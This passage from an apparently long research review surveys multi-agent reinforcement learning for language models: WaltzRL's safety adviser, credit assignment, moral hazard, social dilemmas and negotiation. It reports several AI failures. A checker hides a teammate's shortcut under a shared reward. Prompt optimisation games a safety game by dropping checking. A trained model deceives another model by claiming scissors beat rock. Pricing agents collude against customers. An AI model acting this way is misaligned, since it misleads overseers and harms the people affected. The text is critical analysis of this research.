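Most of the gain came from choosing among finished outputs. With a single attempt, the trained manager's rubric raised the score by only 0.04, but using it to choose the best of eight attempts worked much better than relying on the manager's unaided judgement. The benefit of reinforcement learning over imitation is less certain. It was statistically significant, but the reinforcement-trained manager did better on 22 tasks and worse on 19. Masters and colleagues also report an average improvement per task of 0.044, although their two averages differ by 0.064.

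These experiments measure how well a worker meets a customer's wishes. They include no attacks and do not measure harmful replies or over-refusal. If a customer wanted something harmful, a perfect manager would write a rubric for it. The tests also used one worker at a time, so they do not show whether a rubric can coordinate several. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that the manager could learn criteria that only correlate with good work, such as a formatting style.

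### The cost of a second model

Zhang and colleagues respond to the objection that running two models adds delay by reporting WaltzRL's trigger rate, the share of drafts that the adviser sends back. The rate was 6.7% on AlpacaEval's ordinary prompts, compared with 42.6% for the untrained pair, and it stayed below 50% even on WildJailbreak and OR-Bench. They conclude that the delay is similar to what a safety classifier adds, which developers already accept.

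This understates the extra computation, because the trigger rate counts only revisions and the adviser must read every draft to decide whether to flag it. An ordinary prompt therefore needs about 2.07 model calls on average, and a WildJailbreak prompt about 2.48. A model with a safety classifier needs two calls, but the classifier outputs little more than a label, while the adviser writes out its reasoning first. The user also can't start reading the draft while the adviser is checking it. A defender trained with AdvGame or Self-RedTeam needs only one call, because the attacker is used only during training.

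### Shared blind spots

An attack on WaltzRL has to get past two models, which Zhang and colleagues present as an advantage of keeping the adviser after training. How much this helps depends on how often the models fail on the same prompts. If each model missed 10% of attacks and their failures were independent, 1% of attacks would get past both. If the adviser instead missed half of the attacks that got past the drafting model, 5% would.

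The two models are likely to share failures. Both began as the same Llama model, and the adviser reads the user's prompt as well as the draft, so one deceptive prompt can mislead both. Both were also trained with WildGuard as the judge. If WildGuard misclassifies a certain kind of harmful reply as safe, the drafting model earns a point for writing it, and in stage 1 the adviser loses reward for flagging it. WildGuard also graded the safety tests, so those replies would count as successes there too.

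Using a different judge for the final tests would show how serious this problem is, and using an adviser from another model family might reduce it. ARCANE takes a similar precaution by using language-model judges from different families than the workers they grade. Zhang and colleagues propose training general advisers that can work with many drafting models, but for convenience rather than independence.

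### Nobody looks for the worst case

The drafting model and adviser train on a fixed list of 20,000 prompts. The adviser earns its largest reward for fixing faults in the drafts it sees, and neither model is rewarded for finding prompts on which the pair would fail. Paulus and colleagues, by contrast, train an attacker to look for such prompts.

The FORTRESS results show that the pair's safety carries over to at least one set of attacks from outside the training data. StrongREJECT adds little evidence, because the original model already resisted all of its attacks. But every test used a fixed list of attacks, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks are stronger. They leave those to future work, so WaltzRL has no results like AdvGame's against PAIR and GCG.

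A trained attacker could also supply the prompts while the drafting model and adviser defend together. If the attacker were rewarded only when the final reply is harmful, it would have to search for prompts that defeat both models, which would also reveal the weaknesses they share.

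## Who gets credit when several models share one reward?

WaltzRL rewards its adviser for improving a draft. Many cooperative methods are simpler and give every model the team's score, so a model can earn the full reward without contributing anything. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out how much each model contributed to a shared result.

### A full reward for doing nothing

*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) sets out the standard formal model of a shared-reward game. At step $t$, the environment is in state $s_t$. Each model $i$ receives its own observation $o_t^i$ and chooses an action $a_t^i$. For a language model, the observation is the text it can read and the action is the text it writes. All $n$ models then receive the same reward $R$, and training looks for the policies that maximise

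$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t^1,\dots,a_t^n)\Big],\qquad a_t^i\sim\pi_i(\cdot\mid o_t^i)$$

where a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose model A comments on a question and model B then answers it. B ignores the comment and is right 80% of the time. Both models earn 0.8 on average, although A has done nothing useful.

Suppose four attempts at one question score 1, 1, 1 and 0. GRPO's advantages are +0.58 for each success and −1.73 for the failure, and A's comments receive the same advantages. Training makes three comments more likely and one less likely, although none of them affected the answer. Over many attempts these changes cancel out, because A's comments are unrelated to the results. The shared reward therefore adds noise to A's updates without biasing them, and the noise tends to grow with team size.

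A *counterfactual reward* measures a model's contribution directly, as the team's result with the model minus its result without it:

$$D_i=R(\text{team})-R(\text{team without }i)$$

If A could answer 30% of the questions by itself, its counterfactual reward is $0.8-0.8=0$ and B's is $0.8-0.3=0.5$.

This measure fails when models can replace each other. If two safety checkers each catch every dangerous error, removing either one changes nothing, so both earn zero. Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, start from the Shapley value, which averages a model's contribution over every order in which the team could assemble:

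$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{o}\big[v(B_o\text{ with }i)-v(B_o)\big]$$

Here $o$ runs over the $n!$ possible orders, $B_o$ is the group of models that join before model $i$ in that order, and $v$ is a group's score. The first checker to join adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. But the calculation needs a score for every possible team, or 256 scores for eight models, while the counterfactual reward needs only nine.

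Feng and colleagues therefore used the less compute-intensive measure to study five groups of models, twelve ways of collaborating and twelve datasets. In 12 of 15 combinations of model group and type of collaboration, a model's solo score was not statistically significantly related to its contribution to the team. This may be partly because strong models can replace one another, so a strong model adds little to a team of other strong models.

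### Training one member of a team

Feng and colleagues also train a model for teamwork, using a method they call compositional reinforcement learning (C-RL). The learner is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6 model, and its teammates are three larger, frozen models. The obvious reward is $R(y)-b_q$, where $R(y)$ is the score of the team's answer to question $q$ and $b_q$ is the teammates' average score without the learner. Estimating $b_q$ would require extra runs for every question.

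Those runs turn out to be unnecessary. Like GRPO, C-RL makes $K$ attempts at the same question and subtracts their average reward, so $b_q$ cancels:

$$A_j=\big[R(y_j)-b_q\big]-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K}\big[R(y_l)-b_q\big]=R(y_j)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K}R(y_l)$$

If the team scores 1, 1, 1 and 0 and its other members average 0.6 without the learner, the counterfactual rewards are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and −0.6. Subtracting their mean gives 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.75, the same values the plain team scores would give, because the 0.6 cancels out. C-RL then divides by the standard deviation, which changes only the scale. WaltzRL could not rely on this cancellation because its algorithm compares rewards across different prompts.

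The cancellation also means that an average baseline can't remove the noise in A's rewards. Subtracting the 0.8 that B earns alone would leave the advantages of A's comments unchanged. A better method would replay each attempt without A's comment and keep everything else the same, including the random choices in B's writing. B's answer would not change, so A would earn zero every time. C-RL does not do this, and it gives the same reward to everything the learner writes during an attempt, even if only one message mattered.

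The table shows average team scores out of 100 on eight tasks, including science questions, mathematics, programming for graphics processors and drug design. LLM-Blender merges the models' best answers. In debate, the models revise their answers after reading each other's. SLM-MUX runs several models in parallel and produces a final answer from their outputs. DAPO is another reinforcement learning algorithm.

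| Way of collaborating | Untrained learner | Trained alone, GRPO | Trained alone, DAPO | C-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Blender | 57.2 | 58.7 | 58.8 | 62.0 |
| Debate | 57.4 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 61.4 |
| SLM-MUX | 59.2 | 60.3 | 61.0 | 64.6 |

C-RL had the best result in 21 of the 24 combinations of task and collaboration method, though its average lead in debate was only 1.1 points. It also raised the learner's solo score by 5.3 points on average, so part of the team's gain may come from better individual answers rather than better teamwork. But better solo answers don't always help a team. On one set of multilingual questions, DAPO raised the learner's solo score by 6.2 points and lowered the SLM-MUX team's score by 3.6.

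### Training several members at once

In CORY, the method that Ma, Hu and colleagues (2024) present in *Coevolving with the Other You*, two copies of a model learn together. The *pioneer* answers a question, and the *observer* answers it after reading the pioneer's reply. Each copy receives the sum of both scores:

$$r_{\mathrm{CORY}}=r(x,y_1)+r(x,y_2)$$

PPO then updates each copy separately, with a KL penalty for drifting from the original model. The copies swap roles periodically so that neither comes to depend on seeing the other's answer first. After training, either copy can work alone.

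If the pioneer is right and the observer is wrong, both earn 1. The pioneer can influence the observer's score, but the observer answers second, so the part of its reward that comes from the pioneer's answer doesn't depend on what the observer writes. Because the observer reads the pioneer's answer, however, PPO's value network can learn to predict this part and subtract much of it. When the researchers hid the pioneer's answer from the observer, rewards became unstable, which fits this explanation.

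In the first experiment, GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, learned to complete film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier scoring its output. CORY and ordinary PPO reached similar rewards, but the PPO-trained model drifted more than twice as far from the original. Doubling the size of the model trained with PPO did not solve this drift. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, ordinary PPO's reward peaked after about 50 updates and then fell, while CORY's remained more stable. The CORY-trained Llama 2 model solved 18% of the test problems on its first attempt.

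Multi-agent group relative policy optimisation (MAGRPO) extends GRPO to whole teams. As *MAS-OPD* (2026) describes it, the algorithm samples a group of complete team attempts. At each turn $t$, it adds up the rewards still to come in attempt $j$ and subtracts the group's average:

$$A_t^{(j)}=G_t^{(j)}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K}G_t^{(l)},\qquad G_t^{(j)}=\sum_{t'\ge t}r_{t'}^{(j)}$$

Every model uses this same advantage to update its own actions. Because only future rewards count, a model gets no credit for what the team earned before it acted. But models that act in the same turn still share credit equally. *History Matters* (2026) lists MAGRPO's tasks as collaborative writing and coding over several turns.

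MAPoRL goes further in separating the models' rewards. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, have several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. A trained verifier $V$ estimates the probability that each answer is correct. With $M$ models and $T$ turns, model $i$'s answer $y_{t,i}$ at turn $t$ earns

$$R_{t,i}=\frac{V(y_{t,i})+\sum_{t'=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{t'-t}\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}V(y_{t',j})}{\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma^{t'-t}}$$

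The first term rewards the answer, and the second rewards its possible influence on later answers. Suppose there are two turns, $\gamma=1$, and the final answers average 0.8. A first answer that scores 0.8 receives a reward of 0.8, while one that scores 0 and influences no later answer still receives 0.4. This improves on an equal split, but the formula doesn't distinguish between later answers that improved because of a model's contribution and those that improved in spite of it.

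Park and colleagues trained the 3.4-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini model with multi-agent PPO. They trained only the second and later turns, so first answers stayed the same. One team was trained on ANLI, a set of questions about whether one statement follows from another. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math problems, rose from 67.7% in the first turn to 72.0% in the third, while an untrained team's accuracy fell from 67.7% to 64.0%. When tested without any discussion, models trained on GSM8K did about as well as the untrained model, which suggests that they had learned to use other models' answers rather than to do better math. Supervised training on successful discussions made the team worse.

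Park and colleagues argue that training one model beside fixed partners is not enough. In their simplified game, a model earns $R_{\mathrm{ind}}$ for working alone, a smaller $R_{\mathrm{col}}$ for exploring ideas that might help the team, and $R_{\mathrm{syn}}$ once the team has collaborated enough. Against a partner that collaborates with probability $p$, collaborating is worthwhile only if

$$(R_{\mathrm{syn}}-R_{\mathrm{ind}})\,p\;\ge\;R_{\mathrm{ind}}-R_{\mathrm{col}}$$

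If the rewards are 1 for success, 0.6 for independence and 0.4 for collaboration, $p$ must be at least one half. A model trained with a less helpful partner learns to work alone. C-RL still improved teams with frozen members, perhaps because its collaboration methods already made those members use the learner's answers.

CORY, MAGRPO, MAPoRL and C-RL have been tested on task performance, not alignment. CORY's film-review judge resembles a reward model, but it measures positive sentiment. Feng and colleagues included a safety dataset when they measured models' contributions, but it was not one of C-RL's eight tasks. Of the cooperative methods discussed so far, only WaltzRL measured attack success and over-refusal.

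### When checking has a cost

In these examples, contributing costs a model nothing. In practice, checking another model's plan uses time and computing power, and most of the benefit may go elsewhere. Economists call this problem *moral hazard* in teams. People may make too little effort when others can't observe it and they bear its whole cost but receive only part of the benefit. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applies a 1982 model by the economist Bengt Holmström. If an action costs $\kappa$, adds $\Delta Y$ to the team's output and earns the model a share $\alpha$ of that increase, the action benefits the team but not the model when

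$$\alpha\,\Delta Y<\kappa<\Delta Y$$

In Malenfant's game, two models each choose from a set of options, one of which looks attractive but is secretly unsafe. Before choosing, each model can either answer a separate question for 0.35 points or give up $k$ points to query which of its partner's options is unsafe. It can then post a warning. Each model then chooses, earning 0.15 points for the best safe option and another 0.50 if both models choose correctly. Malenfant measures effort by how often a model makes this query, and separately records whether it passes the information on and whether its partner uses it.

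Suppose a query lowers the payoff by 0.20, models pass on what they learn, and an uninformed model picks the unsafe option. One model's payoffs are then as follows.

| | Partner queries | Partner does not query |
|---|---|---|
| **Model queries** | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| **Model does not query** | 0.50 | 0.35 |

When the cost of querying is between 0.15 and 0.30, each model does better by not querying, whatever its partner does, yet both do better if both query than if neither does. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still queried 70.0% of the time at a cost of 0.30, where a purely self-interested player would have stopped, but only 4.4% of the time at 0.40.

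Malenfant then isolated the private incentive with a scripted partner that made success depend entirely on the model's query. Success was worth 1 point in total, and querying reduced the model's score by $0.35+k$, including the points lost on the other question. A self-interested model should therefore query only if its share exceeds $0.35+k$. Sol never queried when its share was just below this threshold and always queried when it was just above. Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra also switched close to the threshold.

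Claude Fable 5 queried in 97.9% of cases where doing so lowered its own payoff, even though it had calculated the payoffs correctly. In the full game, its query rate was only 5.6% at a query cost of 0.15. This large difference makes it hard to treat willingness to help as a fixed trait of a model. The tests measure how finished models respond to stated payoffs, so they don't show what models would learn from a shared reward during training.

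To study the effects of optimisation, Malenfant used GEPA, a program that rewrites a model's prompt to raise the game score. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new prompts relied on a pattern in the game, where the most attractive option was always the unsafe one. Team success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it, compared with 89.1% and 100% under the original prompt. Optimisation had removed the checking that made the team reliable, and the perfect score did not reveal this.

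Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, uses the kind of replay described earlier. It creates several versions of each episode with the same visible text but different unsafe options, so no visible pattern works in all of them. For each version $h$, it compares the result of querying with the best result without a query:

$$C_i=\max\Big\{0,\;\min_h\big[R(\text{query},h)-\max_a R(\text{no query},a,h)\big]\Big\}$$

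where $a$ is an alternative action. A model gets this credit only if it queries in every version. If querying gains 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 points in four versions, the credit is 0.1. If it loses points in any version, the credit is zero. The optimiser then favours prompts that earn more credit and have a higher worst-case game score.

With prompts chosen this way, Muse queried and succeeded every time, even when Malenfant removed or reversed the pattern. But in the reversed game, only 7.3% of its queries improved the result. CREDIT also changes only prompts, not model weights, and it needs a simulator in which the hidden facts are known and episodes can be replayed, conditions that are much harder to meet in ordinary conversations.

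### Working with unfamiliar partners

Training a team together does not ensure that its members can work with anyone else. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on small mazes. Two models each saw about half the maze and had to agree on every move, with no prescribed way of communicating. Most models could at least partly solve the mazes alone when given both halves, but almost all did worse when paired with a copy of themselves. In one failure, a model gave coordinates as row then column, and its partner read them as column then row.

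Scores also depended on which model spoke first. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 began and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini began. Davidson and colleagues found that o3 usually opened by defining a coordinate system, but partly copied its partner's vaguer style when it spoke second. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weaker models. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have changed.

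A good partner also has to know when to ignore advice. Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, train a model to use helpful suggestions and resist misleading ones. Their objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tU_t\Big]-\lambda_H\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big]-\lambda_I\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s',a)\big]$$

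Here $U_t$ is the task reward, $s$ is the conversation and $a$ is the partner's suggestion. The altered conversation $s'$ adds a statement that the suggestion won't help. The last term penalises the model for responding differently when that statement is added, which discourages it from following advice just because a partner offered it. The task reward still encourages it to use good advice. In one experiment, a penalty weight $\lambda_I$ of 0.2 worked best, while a weight of 1 put too much emphasis on consistency at the expense of the task.

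The trained Llama 3 8B model scored 0.88 out of 1 on a group logic puzzle, compared with 0.82 for DPO and 0.81 for ordinary PPO. But GPT-4o played the partner in both the training conversations and the main tests, so the results show better handling of its suggestions without showing whether the model can work with unfamiliar partners. C-RL's gains carried over to new ways of collaborating, but Feng and colleagues retrained the learner when they switched to different teammates, so their results don't show whether it can work with unfamiliar partners either.

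### Cooperation against the user's wishes

Models that cooperate well could also cooperate on something their user or developer would forbid. Park and colleagues warn that training models to collaborate could help a malicious agent enlist others, but they did not test this.

A shared reward can discourage a model from reporting a teammate's misconduct. Suppose a worker and a checker each earn 1 point when a judge accepts their work. Honest work passes 60% of the time, while a shortcut that the user would reject passes 90% of the time. Both models average 0.9 points if the checker doesn't report the shortcut, but only 0.6 if it does and the worker returns to honest work.

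A counterfactual reward doesn't solve this problem. The objection lowers the team's score from 0.9 to 0.6, so the checker earns −0.3 for objecting and 0 for staying silent. Better credit assignment measures each model's effect on the judge's score more accurately, but it doesn't correct the score when the judge is wrong. Developers could instead reward the checker for finding faults that people later confirm, but then the worker and checker would no longer share one reward.

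## Can models learn to cooperate when their interests differ?

A shared reward removes any conflict between teammates, but models that act for different people will usually have different rewards. A buyer and a seller both gain from a sale, for example, but the buyer's assistant would be rewarded for a lower price and the seller's for a higher one. Some of these situations are *social dilemmas*, in which each player has an incentive to act selfishly, but everyone does worse if they all act selfishly than if they all cooperate.

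The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) uses the following payoffs, with the row player's listed first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

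### Why independent learners end up defecting

Suppose a model cooperates with probability $p$ and its partner with probability $q$. The model's average reward is

$$V(p,q)=3pq+(1-p)(1+4q),\qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial p}=-(1+q)$$

The slope is negative for every $q$, so each update makes the model cooperate less, and the same is true of its partner. If both start by cooperating 90% of the time, each averages 2.89 points at first, 2.25 when both cooperate half the time, and 1 when neither cooperates. Each update raises a model's reward given what its partner is doing at the time, but as both keep updating, they each lose about two thirds of their initial reward.

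When the game is repeated, cooperating can earn more than defecting if the partner reciprocates. *Tit-for-tat*, for example, is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, always cooperating with a tit-for-tat player earns $3/(1-0.9)=30$ points, while always defecting earns $5+0.9/(1-0.9)=14$. But a learner can discover this only if its partner already reciprocates. If the partner's choices don't depend on earlier moves, defecting earns more, just as it does in a single round.

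Sandholm and Crites observed the drift to constant defection in 1996, and Foerster and colleagues found it again in 2018 with policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. Language models might do better because they have absorbed human norms. Piche and colleagues tested this by training Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with a multi-agent version of GRPO on three games of ten rounds each. One was the prisoner's dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B so the models would not recognise it. In another, Split No-Comm, two models divided hats, books and balls that they valued differently.

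The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each model privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The one with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. They exchange messages and then both state how many coins they want. If their requests total more than ten, they receive coins in proportion to what they asked for. When both ask for all ten, each gets five, for a total of 55 points. When the low-value player asks for none and the other takes all ten, the total is 100. The winning hand changes from round to round, so always letting the high-value player take all the coins would earn each player an average of about 50 points a round, compared with 27.5 if both always ask for all ten.

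Every model family ended up playing greedily in every game. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models told the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins.

Training both models on the sum of their rewards gets them to cooperate with each other but lets greedy models exploit them. They earned 49.9 points a round with each other, almost the maximum, but only 17.5 against greedy models, which earned 50.6.

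### Shaping the other player

*Opponent-shaping* drops the assumption that the partner is a fixed part of the environment. The learner chooses its actions partly for their effect on how the partner will behave later. LOLA, the method that Foerster and colleagues introduced, does this by simulating the partner's next update. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two models' parameters and $V^1$ and $V^2$ their average rewards, the learner maximises

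$$V^1\big(\theta_1,\;\theta_2+\eta\nabla_{\theta_2}V^2(\theta_1,\theta_2)\big)$$

The partner's update also depends on the learner's parameters, so LOLA can learn to punish defection in order to teach the partner to cooperate. It learned tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. But the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

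Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, avoid the simulated update. They assume that the partner favours actions that benefit it, choosing action $b$ in situation $s$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^2(s,b))$, where $Q^2$ is the partner's expected future reward. The argument has four steps.

1. The learner's behaviour affects $Q^2$. If it punishes defection, defecting becomes less valuable to the partner.
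2. The partner's choices depend on $Q^2$, so the learner can influence them through its own policy.
3. The learner's gradient therefore gains a term, $\beta A^1_t\nabla_{\theta_1}Q^2(s_t,b_t)$. It multiplies how good the partner's action was for the learner by the learner's influence on that action.
4. $Q^2$ depends on what the learner does afterwards. Collecting everything that involves the learner's action at step $t$ gives a new advantage to use in training:

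$$A^*_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t$$

Here $A^1$ and $A^2$ are the learner's and partner's advantages, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\beta$ now sets the strength of the added term. Ordinary training uses only $A^1_t$. The added term multiplies how well the interaction has gone for the learner so far by how much the current action benefits the partner.

Suppose that cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the learner and +2 for the partner, with $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$. If the previous round went well for the learner, with an advantage of +2, the new advantage is $-1+0.5\times0.9\times1.8\times2=+0.62$, and training makes cooperation more likely. If the previous round went badly, with an advantage of −2, the new advantage is −2.62, and training makes cooperation less likely. The learner learns to repay good treatment and punish bad treatment,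 much as tit-for-tat does.

Duque and colleagues prove that the added term disappears when the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. This keeps good equilibria stable, but constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the method has to steer the models away from defection before they settle into it. Piche and colleagues found that when the term's strength, $\beta$, was too large, models could increase the term by doing badly themselves, because two negative advantages have a positive product.

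The formula extends to larger groups by adding up the advantages of all the other players (*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, 2026).

### Cooperation that resists exploitation

Piche and colleagues made two changes to apply the method to language models. They calculated advantages by comparing several complete games that started from the same random conditions. They also kept old versions of the model and used one as the partner in about half of the games. The table shows average rewards per round for Qwen2.5 7B.

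| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual greed, for comparison | 1.0 | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No old versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No group comparison | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the added term, the models were greedy in all three games even though they still played against old versions of themselves. Playing against varied opponents helped ARLAS's agent, but it was not enough to produce cooperation here.

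The trained models also did fairly well against greedy partners. In Trust-and-Split, they earned 26.2 points to the greedy models' 30.0, a far smaller gap than for models trained on summed rewards. They were less fair to cooperative partners, earning 44.9 points while those partners earned 37.1.

Piche and colleagues also ran a harder test, an adaptive attack in which they trained a new model to exploit a frozen one. Within about 50 updates, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with little reasoning. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Another learner exploited GPT-5 nano in a similar way, though that test was run only once. A learner trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment model could not exploit it and learned to cooperate.

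A prompt that told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games, so the training seems to add something that prompting does not. The training is not yet reliable, though. Two of eight runs converged to greedy play, and all three attempts to train Olmo 3, a model from another family, ended in malformed text. The experiments also cover only two players at a time. Opponent-shaping can also be used for exploitation. ShapeLLM, another 2025 method, trained language models to steer their opponents into positions where they could be exploited.

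### Rewarding moral principles

Developers can also change what a model wants from the game. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on two ethical theories. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. The deontological reward, which is based on duty, penalises the model for defecting against a partner that has just cooperated:

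$$R_{\mathrm{util}}=r^1+r^2,\qquad R_{\mathrm{deon}}=\begin{cases}-\xi & \text{if the model defects after its partner cooperated}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The two rewards lead models to treat a hostile partner differently. With the payoffs at the start of this section, the utilitarian reward for cooperating is 6 if the partner cooperates and 5 if it defects, compared with 5 and 2 for defecting. A utilitarian model would therefore keep cooperating even with a partner that defected every time. The deontological rule leaves the model free to retaliate. If a developer combined it with the ordinary payoff and set $\xi$ to 3, the model would get a higher reward by cooperating after its partner had cooperated and by defecting after its partner had defected, which again favours something like tit-for-tat.

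Moral rewards could also make a model unlearn selfish play from earlier training. Some of the learned behaviour carried over to four other games with simple payoff tables, though the utilitarian policy did not always succeed. This may be because a model can earn the full utilitarian reward in the prisoner's dilemma by always cooperating, without learning to compare the players' combined payoffs. That habit would fail in a game where mutual defection produced the larger combined payoff.

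*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar to show that the model learned a general principle. This seems right, because all of these games offer a choice between two labelled moves, and a model that handles them well might still behave selfishly when negotiating by email.

### How current models behave without special training

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, on four social dilemmas. In single-round games, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, often cooperated.

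Each model was instructed to maximise its own points, so defecting was the correct way to follow the instructions. These results therefore measure strategic reasoning more than character. In Malenfant's experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 understood the payoffs perfectly and still helped its partner in 46.3% of the cases where helping lowered its own score.

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules of the games but not the models. Players either met the same partner repeatedly or met new partners whose past behaviour they could see. In another version, they could let a mediator decide for them according to a public plan. In the last, they could sign contracts that attached payments to particular moves. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

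A contract works by changing the payoffs. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above, a contract requires a player that defects against a cooperator to give that cooperator 3 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 2 points instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector earns 3 instead of 0, so cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does.

In the next table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of simulated selection, in which high-scoring models become more common and low-scoring ones die out.

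| Rules | Six models, equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their recent record | 0.32 | – |
| New partners, with a fuller record | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation at an equilibrium, although the version with only partners' recent records requires a weaker kind of equilibrium. In practice, reputation worked poorly, and more information about partners made it worse. Selection pushed the single-round game further towards defection but increased cooperation under the other rules for which they could measure it. This suggests that models can cooperate under competitive pressure as long as the rules reward cooperation. But the simulation only changes how common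 each existing model is, so it doesn't show what further training would do to any of them.

### Training by negotiation

*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) gives two copies of Qwen3 14B opposing personas, such as one that wants to cut costs and one that wants the highest quality. The copies discuss a dilemma for up to seven turns, and GPT-4o mini judges whether they have agreed on a plan. If they have, it scores the final answer from 0 to 5 for how well the answer expands people's knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. If they haven't, the reward is zero. GRPO trains one copy on its part of the conversation while the other stays frozen.

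GPT-5.2 then compared answers to new conflicts. With random sampling, it preferred the negotiation-trained model to the original in 63.0% of comparisons and to a model trained alone in 72.8%. These figures exclude cases where its verdict changed with the order of the answers. On open-ended questions, however, the negotiation-trained model won only 40.4% of comparisons with the model trained alone when judged on the values that the training rewarded.

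These results do not establish that negotiation caused the improvement. The single model used for comparison was not trained on the same dilemmas, and Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the personas, dilemmas, dialogue and training algorithm separately. The study lacks a control in which a single model receives the same dilemmas and both personas and is rewarded for writing a compromise directly.

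The reward also depends only on the joint answer, so neither persona gains by exploiting the other. The training therefore teaches models to reconcile conflicting instructions, which is easier than cooperating when a model could gain by cheating.

### When cooperation harms other people

So far, success has meant higher payoffs for the players, but cooperation between players can hurt people outside the game. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them \$5, to 100 customers who buy from the cheaper shop. If both charge \$8, each sells to 50 customers and earns \$150. A shop that cuts its price to \$7 takes every customer and earns \$200, while its rival earns nothing. If both charge \$7, each earns \$100. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the shops cooperate by charging \$8, and the customers then pay \$100 more in total than they would at \$7.

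Language models can reach this kind of outcome without being told to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two pricing agents competed repeatedly, with instructions to maximise long-term profit. They could not communicate and did not know that their rival was a machine, yet they quickly and consistently settled on prices well above the competitive level. An August 2026 version of the study reports similar results with GPT-5.2.

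The agents' behaviour resembled a gradual tit-for-tat, in which one agent's price cut led its rival to charge lower prices for several periods. To test whether reasoning about price wars contributed to the high prices, Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's written reasoning at one point with text that warned against a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Small changes to the prompt also affected prices, which rose when it repeated the importance of long-term profit and were lower, though still above the competitive level, when it mentioned that a lower price could increase sales.

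In the experiments in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents selling several products colluded in a different way, by dividing the markets between them. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites field evidence on pricing software in general, from a study of German petrol stations. Margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted such software, but not when only one did. Collusion is usually harder to sustain as the number of firms grows, and most of the experiments involve only two.

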